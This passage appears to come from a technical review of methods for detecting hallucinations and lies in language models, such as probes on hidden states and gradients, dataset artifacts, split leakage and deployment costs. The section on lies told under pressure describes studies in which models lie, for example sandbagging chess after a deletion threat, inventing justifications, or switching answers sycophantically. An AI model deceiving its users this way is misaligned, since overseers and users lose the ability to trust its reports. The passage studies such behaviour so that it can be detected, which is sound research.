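$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i\,(F_i - A_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that every difference points the same way, for instance from female to male. The score of a new example is the cosine similarity between its signal and $d$. The signal can be a hidden state, a gradient with respect to a hidden state or a gradient with respect to the weights. The calculation is the same for all three, so this comparison is close to the test missing from the Grad Detect paper.

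The hidden states before the pronoun are the same for "he" and "she", so the hidden-state method uses the hidden states after the model has processed the pronoun. The gradient methods use the position before it, with the pronoun as the loss target. Both types of method have access to the word in real use because it is part of the text being checked.

The detection score is the lowest of several measures, including the AUROC against neutral text and against each competing class, if there are any. Hidden states were best at detection overall, but gradients were better for intervention, which means adding the direction $d$ to the hidden states or weights to change what the model writes next. With simple averaging, gradients with respect to hidden states were about twice as effective for intervention as the hidden states themselves.

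Drechsel and Herbold give individual results for five of the models on eight tasks. The table shows the average detection scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | All eight tasks | Without language identification | Emotion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 95.5 | 95.1 | 82.8 |
| Average difference, hidden states | 93.8 | 93.5 | 81.4 |
| Average difference, gradients of hidden states | 87.7 | 91.9 | 90.5 |
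| Average difference, gradients of weights | 87.3 | 90.9 | 85.2 |

Most of the gap comes from one task, recognising whether a text is in English, French or German. Without it, the simple hidden-state method leads the gradient methods by only about two to three points. Both gradient methods did better than both hidden-state methods at recognising positive and negative emotion words so, as with EleutherAI's NLI result, the best method overall isn't the best for every task.

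None of the fifteen tasks is to detect false statements. Three concern facts about cities, such as "Pilibhit is a city in the continent of Asia", but the detector only has to recognise the reference to Asia, without judging whether Pilibhit is there. The word "Asia" is nearly enough for that. A truth detector has to assess how a word relates to the rest of the sentence, because "Canberra" is true after "The capital of Australia is" and false after "The capital of Brazil is".

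Five algorithmic tasks come closer to testing truthfulness, because each pairs a right completion with a wrong one. After "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =", for example, "red" is right and "blue" is wrong. However, the detection scores for these tasks appear to be based on comparing right completions only with ordinary text, so a detector could succeed by recognising the unusual format. The study is therefore relevant to truthfulness only by analogy. A direct test would use pairs such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", and measure how well the detector separates true statements from false ones on facts left out of training.

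## Tests with cleaner data, new domains and deliberate lies

"Canberra" and "Sydney" are a fair pair of test answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" because nothing about the words themselves shows which answer is true. True and false answers in the common benchmarks are less evenly matched. If the true ones often contain "not", or the false ones are usually longer, a probe can learn those patterns instead of truthfulness, and its score won't carry over to text without them.

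### Clues in the wording of TruthfulQA

In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, with one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, tests how far the wording alone gives the true answer away. Its classifier never receives the question, only six numbers per answer:

- whether the answer begins with a negation
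- how many negation words it contains, such as "no", "not" and "nothing"
- how often it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its words are

A logistic regression on these numbers labels 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. The regression relies mostly on negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592.

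This happens because the questions invite misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial, such as that nothing happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. A probe can learn to treat denials as true without learning much about truth.

The clue matters most for probes trained on TruthfulQA's own answers. Kamat and colleagues, Grünefeld and colleagues and the SemGrad paper used only the questions and had models write the answers. On these questions, a model's denials may also be true more often than its other replies, so a detector that takes the reply as input could still benefit from the clue, though probably less.

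### What cleaning removes

The audit's remedy, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. For each feature $f$, let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the difference between the true and the false answer in pair $i$, in standard deviations. Let $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ be the average difference over all pairs, and $\beta_f$ the weight the classifier gives the feature. The pair's score is

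$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

where the last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the usual direction and 0 otherwise. Suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and word count 0.2, and true answers usually have more of both. If a pair's true answer is two standard deviations higher on negation but one lower on word count, the pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its word count adds nothing.

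The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then restores any removed pair that doesn't raise the AUROC above that limit. This leaves 476 pairs, on which the six features reach an AUROC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. Only 1 of the 10 politics questions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. The cleaned set ranks 14 language models in much the same order as the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915, against an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size).

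A low score for six features doesn't rule out other clues. The audit cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), whose fine-tuned language model picked the true answer 83% of the time on the two-choice version without seeing the questions. Some of that accuracy presumably comes from knowledge, since "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is recognisably false even without the question.

The more interesting question for probes is whether they actually use the clues. To find out, the researchers had a language model write two sets of 131 new pairs and checked the answers against sources. One set covers common misconceptions and reverses the usual wording. The false answer begins with a negation, hedges and runs long, while the true one is a short positive statement. The other set covers neutral factual questions in natural wording. The researchers then trained logistic regressions on the average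 last-layer hidden state of TruthfulQA answers and had them pick the true answer from each new pair, where guessing gives 50%. These are the results for the six generative language models:

| Model | Reversed wording: full training set | Reversed wording: cleaned set | Natural wording: full training set | Natural wording: cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
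| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47.3% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |

The Llama probe does far worse than guessing after training on the full dataset, so it must depend heavily on wording. The cleaned set's smaller size can't explain the improvement from cleaning, because a random subset of 476 pairs gave 24.2%. The probe stays below 50% even with cleaned data, so it still relies on some misleading pattern. None of the probes does well on natural wording, and cleaning doesn't reliably help there. Last-layer averages are weak inputs, and better probes might depend less on style.

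### HaluEval and supplied answers

The question-answering part of HaluEval has a much cruder fault: its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 there. EGH and SAPLMA both scored above 95% accuracy on this task, and answer length may account for most of that accuracy.

The lengths differ because ChatGPT was prompted to write the false answers, while the true ones are short reference answers. The difference should largely disappear if the examined model answers the questions itself. *PARALLAX* tested this with DRIFT, a linear probe on the differences between hidden states at several layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 on the model's own answers.

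The direction of this result is believable, but its size is doubtful. In the supplied format, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer, so the two formats differ in more than where the text came from. Another table in the same paper gives an AUROC of only 0.64 for the same probe on the supplied answers. The text baseline scored 0.98, but it uses the reference answer's wording, which is a form of target leakage. The six-feature audit is better evidence that HaluEval is easy.

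*PARALLAX* also reports AUROCs of about 0.91 for SAPLMA and DRIFT on HaluBench, which it describes as text the models generated freely. But *Judging by the Cover* found that HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval, with the original labels. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.971 on those examples. The AUROCs of about 0.91 are therefore poor evidence that these probes work on a model's own answers.

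The dataset's questions can still be used. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model the question and a passage containing the answer. It withholds the false answer and later uses it to help label the model's reply. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, also has the examined model generate the responses, and saves the model's hidden states as it does so. The drawback is that each new model needs its own labels.

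### Answers to one question on both sides of the split

TriviaQA contains no false answers, so researchers have to collect them from a model, often by sampling several answers to each question. This avoids the clues in HaluEval but makes another error possible. Suppose a model is asked the question about Australia ten times and answers "Sydney" nine times. If a random three quarters of all answers go into the training set, the probe will probably be trained on seven or eight of these ten. It can learn that answers to this question are usually false, and it will then classify most of the held-out ones correctly without any evidence about the individual answer.

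*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) calculates how often a question ends up on both sides of such a split. With ten answers, the chance is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

The paper names two published detectors, HARP and ACT-ViT, that split their data this way. Readers can't spot the problem from the sizes of the training and test sets, so they have to check the description or the code.

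Questions about the same person can cause a similar overlap. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors on ScientistQA, which has several questions about each scientist. A small neural network scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77 on three models when all questions about a person stayed together, and 0.86 to 0.90 with a random split. Part of the gap may come from a simultaneous switch from pooled cross-validation to a single held-out set. A perturbation-based detector gained only 0.01 to 0.03 from the random split on the same questions, so the effect of the overlap depends a lot on what the classifier can memorise.

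The error can also lower a score. In a dataset used by *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example has two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises the first will give the second the same label, which is wrong. At layer 8, accuracy was 24.4% with a random split and 56% when both versions were kept in the same set. Using the random split to choose a layer would therefore have been misleading.

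Sometimes the split makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared both kinds of split for probes that detect errors in variants of the same problems, and the AUROCs for five models agreed to within 0.003. But researchers have to run the comparison to find this out. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that the wrong split had inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. The later paper splits the data by question and resamples whole questions to compute confidence intervals, since several answers to one question are not independent observations.

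### From English to Arabic

Even when training and test data are split correctly, both come from the same dataset. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on answers in one language or dataset and tested them on another. The questions came from TruthfulQA, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, an Arabic dataset that adds topics such as religion, Arab culture and mathematics. Six models that can handle Arabic wrote the answers, including the Arabic-focused ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels agreed with a human annotator's on 91% of a sample of 180.

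The detector is a small neural network with three groups of features. For hidden states, it receives two measures of how much they change from one selected layer to the next, averaged over the answer's tokens. The second group applies the same measures to attention, and the third summarises the token probabilities. That third group contains a "mean probability gradient":

$$f_{\text{grad}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left|\,p^{\max}_{t+1} - p^{\max}_t\right|$$

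Here $p^{\max}_t$ is the probability of the most likely token at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The feature measures how much the model's confidence changes from one token to the next. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the feature is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35. Neither this feature nor the comparisons between layers use a loss target or a backward pass, so the study does not test loss gradients, despite the feature's name.

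The table gives the AUROCs for all features together.

| Training data | Test data | Mean of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | same | 0.72 | 0.67–0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | same | 0.75 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HalluScore | same | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.63 | 0.43–0.78 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.58 | 0.44–0.66 |
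| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.55–0.86 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.44–0.74 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, English | 0.59 | 0.51–0.65 |

On average, detector performance drops more when the language changes than when the dataset changes within Arabic, but the results vary widely between models. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English did as well on Arabic answers as one trained on Arabic (both scored 0.78). For SILMA, detectors did worse than guessing both from English to Arabic and from Arabic to English. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on many languages represent English and Arabic text more similarly.

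Training on the Arabic TruthfulQA and testing on HalluScore gave a slightly better average than training on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions, but a simpler reason may be that the models got almost everything wrong. For Phi-4-mini, the detector had an F1 score of 97.77 in every run, which is the score for calling all 206 test answers false if 197 of them were. That would leave nine true answers in the test set, too few for a stable AUROC, and the training set would have not many more than nine per 200.

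The changes between layers were the most useful features when the language stayed the same. When it changed, attention and probabilities often did as well or better, but no group was very predictive alone. Probabilities were the weakest group overall. Combining all three groups was the safest choice because the best single group varied by model. For transfer between languages, the researchers also rescaled the features separately in the training and test data. Doing this in a product would require a batch of answers in the new language, but the answers wouldn't need labels.

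### Lies told under pressure

The remaining studies test detectors of deliberate lies. None of these detectors takes loss gradients as input, but the results still matter for gradient methods, because a classifier trained on gradients would learn from the same kinds of examples and could learn the same accidental patterns.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again in a situation that encouraged a different answer, and checked whether the two answers contradicted each other. In one setting, a chess-playing model was told in its system prompt that it would be deleted if its rating rose too high. In another, a star marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model picked that option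 but justified it with a made-up argument about the subject.

A model can also contradict itself at random, so GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of the labels. It agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, with about ten examples per type.

The simplest way to detect a lie is to ask the model, "Did you lie?" Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the prompt and the type of lie. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied in the conversation.

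The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question with a single letter, using about 5,000 examples for each type of lie. On types of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On types left out, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the prompted model's, and longer training didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

The detectors transferred little, and only between superficially similar tasks. A detector trained on models that deny being able to draw with text characters also detected models that deliberately play bad chess, since both involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. One possible explanation for the poor transfer is that the label refers to something the model can't access. With the starred option, the part of the computation that writes the justification may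 have no information about why the model chose that answer. A model playing a press officer might also not represent its statements as lies, in which case the detector can only learn to recognise the role.

According to Hopkins and colleagues, detectors had already failed to generalise across types of lie on the *Liars' Bench* benchmark (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). One suspected cause was off-policy data, meaning text the models hadn't generated themselves. Hopkins and colleagues used the models' own lies and saw much the same failure, so off-policy data can't be the only cause. However, the only detectors they tested were fine-tuned and prompted models, and they leave open whether classifiers on internal signals would do better.

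*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a model that lies strategically has to keep track of the truth it conceals, which a probe could detect. But the team expects generalisation to be harder for probes than for language models acting as judges, because a new probe starts with no knowledge of the world.

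### Truth directions in several domains

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on hidden states across several kinds of truth and lying. Earlier work had left open whether models have one general truth direction or several specialised ones. Ying and colleagues argue that models have both, as well as directions of intermediate generality.

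Their main model is Llama 3.3 70B. They trained logistic regressions on layer 33, using the average hidden state over the tokens of the statement or reply. Five datasets contain true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Two more contain lies:

- In sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question and then switches to a different answer after a user who claims expertise states a preference for it. These replies are on-policy.
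- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt says "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset follows. A true statement counts as the lie here, because the user expects a false one.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked on one another's datasets and on some earlier tests of strategic deception, but they scored about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them in the wrong order.

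The expectation-inverted result is less worrying than it looks for a detector of false outputs. Such a detector should accept "The Earth orbits the sun" even if the user asked for a falsehood, because the statement is true, but the dataset labels it as an output to flag. Sycophancy is the more serious failure, because there the model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compare the directions of two probes, $w_A$ and $w_B$, with a cosine similarity that takes the test data's covariance $\Sigma$ into account:

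$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose hidden states have two entries, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92. But the second entry hardly varies, so the probes rank examples almost identically, and the similarity adjusted for variance is 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Computing the adjusted measure for a new domain requires a probe trained there, so it can't replace a test in that domain.

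A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, but that training on one domain fails to find it.

In principle, such a probe could also be a sum of specialised directions. If the truth direction is (1, 0) for factual statements and (0, 1) for replies to opinionated users, a probe along (1, 1) separates true from false in both, even though the two directions have nothing in common. The researchers found several perpendicular directions that each work across all domains, but each of these might also be such a sum. Either way, the successful probe needed labeled examples of sycophantic lies.

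Some of the difficulty seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, nineteen teams competed to build lie detectors in Aletheia's Quest, which Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran. The models they examined came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families, had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and included versions fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. In one track, detectors could use only the conversation, further questions to the model and a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also use the examined model's internals. EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month, but another team overtook it on the last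 day.

EleutherAI's judge first answers the user's question without seeing the model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims and decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It decides twice, with the two options in opposite order, to cancel any bias toward the first option. The version with internal access also uses the probability the examined model gives to "yes" or "no" when asked whether the reply was honest. This version uses a linear probe on hidden states only for conversations that involve tools and contain no checkable claim. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three model families on the two validation datasets.

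| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' best probe on average | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, without internals | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Internal access added about 0.02, but the table doesn't show how much of that came from the probe and how much from the yes-or-no question. The team had tuned its detectors on feedback from these same datasets, so all of its scores are probably somewhat too high.

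After the competition, the team ran five probes on a collection of 28 test sets. Each probe did very well on some sets, but each also ranked lies below honest replies on at least one set, by a statistically significant margin. This is why the final system used its one probe sparingly.

The judge may have done well partly because it knew the facts. Most of the lies in the competition's development data were plain factual errors, such as "Fiji is not a country; it is a brand of bottled water". To test how much this knowledge helps, the team chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, an apology saying that the model doesn't know. The reply is false for the first group and true for the second, but its text gives no clue to which is which. Three judges still told the groups apart with AUROCs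 of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question itself worked even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because language models tend to know the same things.

That shortcut fails when the examined model has information the judge lacks, or when the lie concerns the model's own goals or actions. EleutherAI expects such cases to become more important as models take on longer tasks, where their reports can mislead by omission without containing a false claim.

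## Which signals can be computed in use

A deployed system never has the reference answer, so when a model says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the system can't compute a gradient towards "Canberra". The other signals remain available, but they appear at different points, depending on whether they need only the question, part of the answer or all of it. Some also need access or software that most users and many servers lack.

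### Before, during and after the answer

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model generates its answer from detection after it has processed the whole answer. A system can also check each token as the model generates it. Earlier checks have less evidence to use but leave more options. Before the answer begins, the system can look up the facts or decline to reply. Partway through, it can stop generating. After the answer is complete, it can still withhold it or add a warning, but the user has already waited.

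The table lists the main signals from the previous sections by when a system can first compute them. The last column covers preparation before deployment, and the other columns cover a new question once the system is in use.

| Moment | Signal | Reference answer | Finished answer | Weights | Backward pass | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Hidden state at the end of the question | no | no | yes | no | yes |
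| Before | Gradient towards a fixed reply | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Before | Attribution patching on a yes-or-no question | no | no | yes | yes | trusted examples only |
| During | Hidden states, token by token | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| During | Token probabilities | no | no | no, if the service returns them | no | for the threshold |
| After | Hidden state at the exact answer or last token | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
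| After | Agreement among sampled answers | no | several | no | no | for the threshold |
| After | Size of the gradient for the model's own answer | no | yes | yes | yes | for the threshold |
| After | Direction of the gradient for the text's own words | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| After | Change in hidden states without the question or documents | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| After | Gradient of the divergence with and without the question | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
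| After | Change in log-probability without the documents | no | yes | yes, or a service that scores given text | no | for the threshold |
| After | Another model's hidden states as it reads the answer | no | yes | the other model's | no | yes |
| After | A language model's verdict on the answer | no | yes | no | no | optional |
| Never | Gradient towards the reference answer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

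### Predicting errors from the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the first signal in the table on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a mass-mean probe, the simple kind that Marks and Tegmark introduced, on TriviaQA questions the model had got right or wrong. They compared it with two baselines. One was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the model states when asked. The other was a classifier that reads only the question's text, trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. These are the mean AUROCs over the six models:

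| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beats the probe for five of the six models, so recognising the kind of question is enough there. The hidden states are more useful on new topics, where the text classifier loses much of its accuracy. Even then, the probe isn't always the best choice, as Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

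No method trained on trivia could predict success on the word problems. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on all the datasets, so the hidden states contain some relevant information, but along a different direction than for trivia.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a probe at the end of the question to predict what a model will do, not whether it will be right. The probe makes a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the model answers as usual. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of the predictions above it were correct on held-out examples. When predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would decline to answer, the probe was confident on 15% of the questions in one dataset and 44% in another, and more than 90% of these predictions were correct.

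The same approach failed to predict whether the model would choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, with accuracy close to guessing. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can't detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge the model lacks. The format may also have contributed, because lucky guesses add noise to the labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason.

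A system that can wait for the model's answer may not need a probe. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected errors at least as well as a probe in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper therefore recommends probes mainly for decisions that must be made before the first word, such as whether to search for documents, and suggests combining them with confidence scores.

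### Detecting invented details as they appear

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, most of them correct, so a single score for the whole text isn't very useful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for individual names, dates and citations that a model has made up. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each of these items in the models' long answers and label it as supported or not. A linear probe trained on these labels scores every token from its hidden state. Each item gets the highest score among its tokens because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

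They also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to the model's weights. This improves detection but can also change the model's answers. Penalizing divergence from the original model's predictions keeps the change small. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and the share of false items that the LoRA version finds when it also flags 10% of the true ones. Math solutions aren't divided into items, so each is scored as a whole.

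| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | False items found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (math problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes needed long answers in their training data. Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text, while those trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on trivia. Labeling errors may make the probes look less accurate than they are. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items, and in a test with planted errors, Claude wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

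Obeso and colleagues then used the LoRA probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model when the probe's score was high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

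In math, the evidence of whether a solution is correct becomes stronger as the model works through the problem. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers on the first 32 and last 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's solutions. The classifiers did better than chance even on the first few tokens, and did best near the end. Their system accepts a solution with a high score and otherwise generates several more and takes a majority vote.

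### What a gradient requires from a server

A probe reuses hidden states the forward pass has already produced. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Llama 2 7B took 4.33 seconds to generate an answer, and the probes added 0.15 to 5.62 milliseconds when they processed answers in batches.

Computing a gradient takes much more memory. When a model only generates text, it can discard most of a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. The backward pass starts at the last layer and uses those results again, so the system must store or recompute them. In the same paper, the hidden states alone took up 24 MB for 96 tokens. At that rate, the hidden states for a text of 10,000 tokens would take up about 2.5 GB, and the backward pass also uses results from inside each layer.

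Software is a further obstacle, because companies usually run models on inference engines, which save time and memory by leaving out features that researchers use during development. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM, a major open-source engine, doesn't provide access even to hidden states by default. Their plug-in adds this access, and one of its examples is a probe that estimates the risk of hallucination before the first output token. It captures or changes values during the forward pass, and none of its examples computes a gradient.

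Reading hidden states can also slow a server down. Ko and colleagues report only a small overhead for their plug-in, but Piotrowski and colleagues warn of a significant slowdown when a system extracts states from many sampled answers.

To get gradients, a company could send each finished answer to a second copy of the model running in ordinary training software. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the copy's weights alone would take up 140 GB. The extra time might be acceptable, because the copy can process all the tokens at once. SemGrad added 0.20 seconds to a short answer, but Grad Detect's published timings conflict. Checking a long answer repeatedly while the model writes it would take more computation, because each check needs its own backward pass.

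### Who has access

A model's developer can compute its hidden states and gradients because it has the weights, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. A customer of a service that returns only text can't, but can still sample several answers, ask follow-up questions or give the text to another model.

That other model can have its own probe. *Grounding Probes* does this with text from several generators, two with closed weights. Leaving a generator's text out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues found similar transfer among five open models, where a probe's score on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model processing it lacked the relevant knowledge. The same problem is likely when a customer uses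 a small open model to check a much larger closed one.

### Probes in products

Two companies have described activation probes in live products, but neither uses them to detect false answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each request, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars.

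Much of their work dealt with long prompts. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. In a long prompt, hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. The probe they selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3% of attacks in long prompts. A truthfulness probe that averages over a whole answer could similarly miss one false date in a long report.

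The other product is at the Japanese company Rakuten. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find personal data in users' messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The probes run on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one, so they don't need the main model's weights. They cost 10 to 500 times less than language-model judges of comparable accuracy. Their F1 score was 96%, against 51% when Goodfire asked the same small model to find the data.

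vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* does deal with hallucinations in production. Its first step is a separate text classifier that decides whether a prompt needs fact-checking, which lets creative requests skip the slower check. That check takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source documents and 365 with 16,000. There seems to be no public account of a deployed truthfulness detector that uses gradients, though a company could run one without announcing it.

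### Base rates

Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and 20% of true ones. If half of 1,000 answers are false, it raises 400 correct alarms and 100 wrong ones, so 80% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are false, it flags 40 of them along with 190 of the 950 true answers, so only 17% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are false, $r$ the share of false answers the detector flags and $f$ the share of true answers it flags, then the share of correct alarms is

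$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on $\pi$. Accuracy on a balanced test set, as in the Grad Detect experiments, doesn't reveal it either.

The LoRA probe on LongFact flags 72% of the false items and 10% of the true ones. If one item in twenty is false, about 27% of the items it flags are false. False flags are a bigger problem in long answers if the system stops at the first flag. If an answer has 20 items, all true, and each has a 10% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%, assuming the flags are independent.

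Whether this matters depends on what the system does with flagged answers. Withholding 190 true answers to stop 40 false ones would annoy most users. Sending all 230 flagged answers to a slower check may be worthwhile, because checking only 23% of the answers would cover 80% of the errors.

### Setting the threshold

If a detector's score is a reliable probability $p$ that an answer is false, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a false answer and $C_a$ the cost of flagging a true one. Flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_a$ and not flagging one of $p\,C_m$, so the system should flag the answer when

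$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.10. Kramár and colleagues instead give the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many ordinary users.

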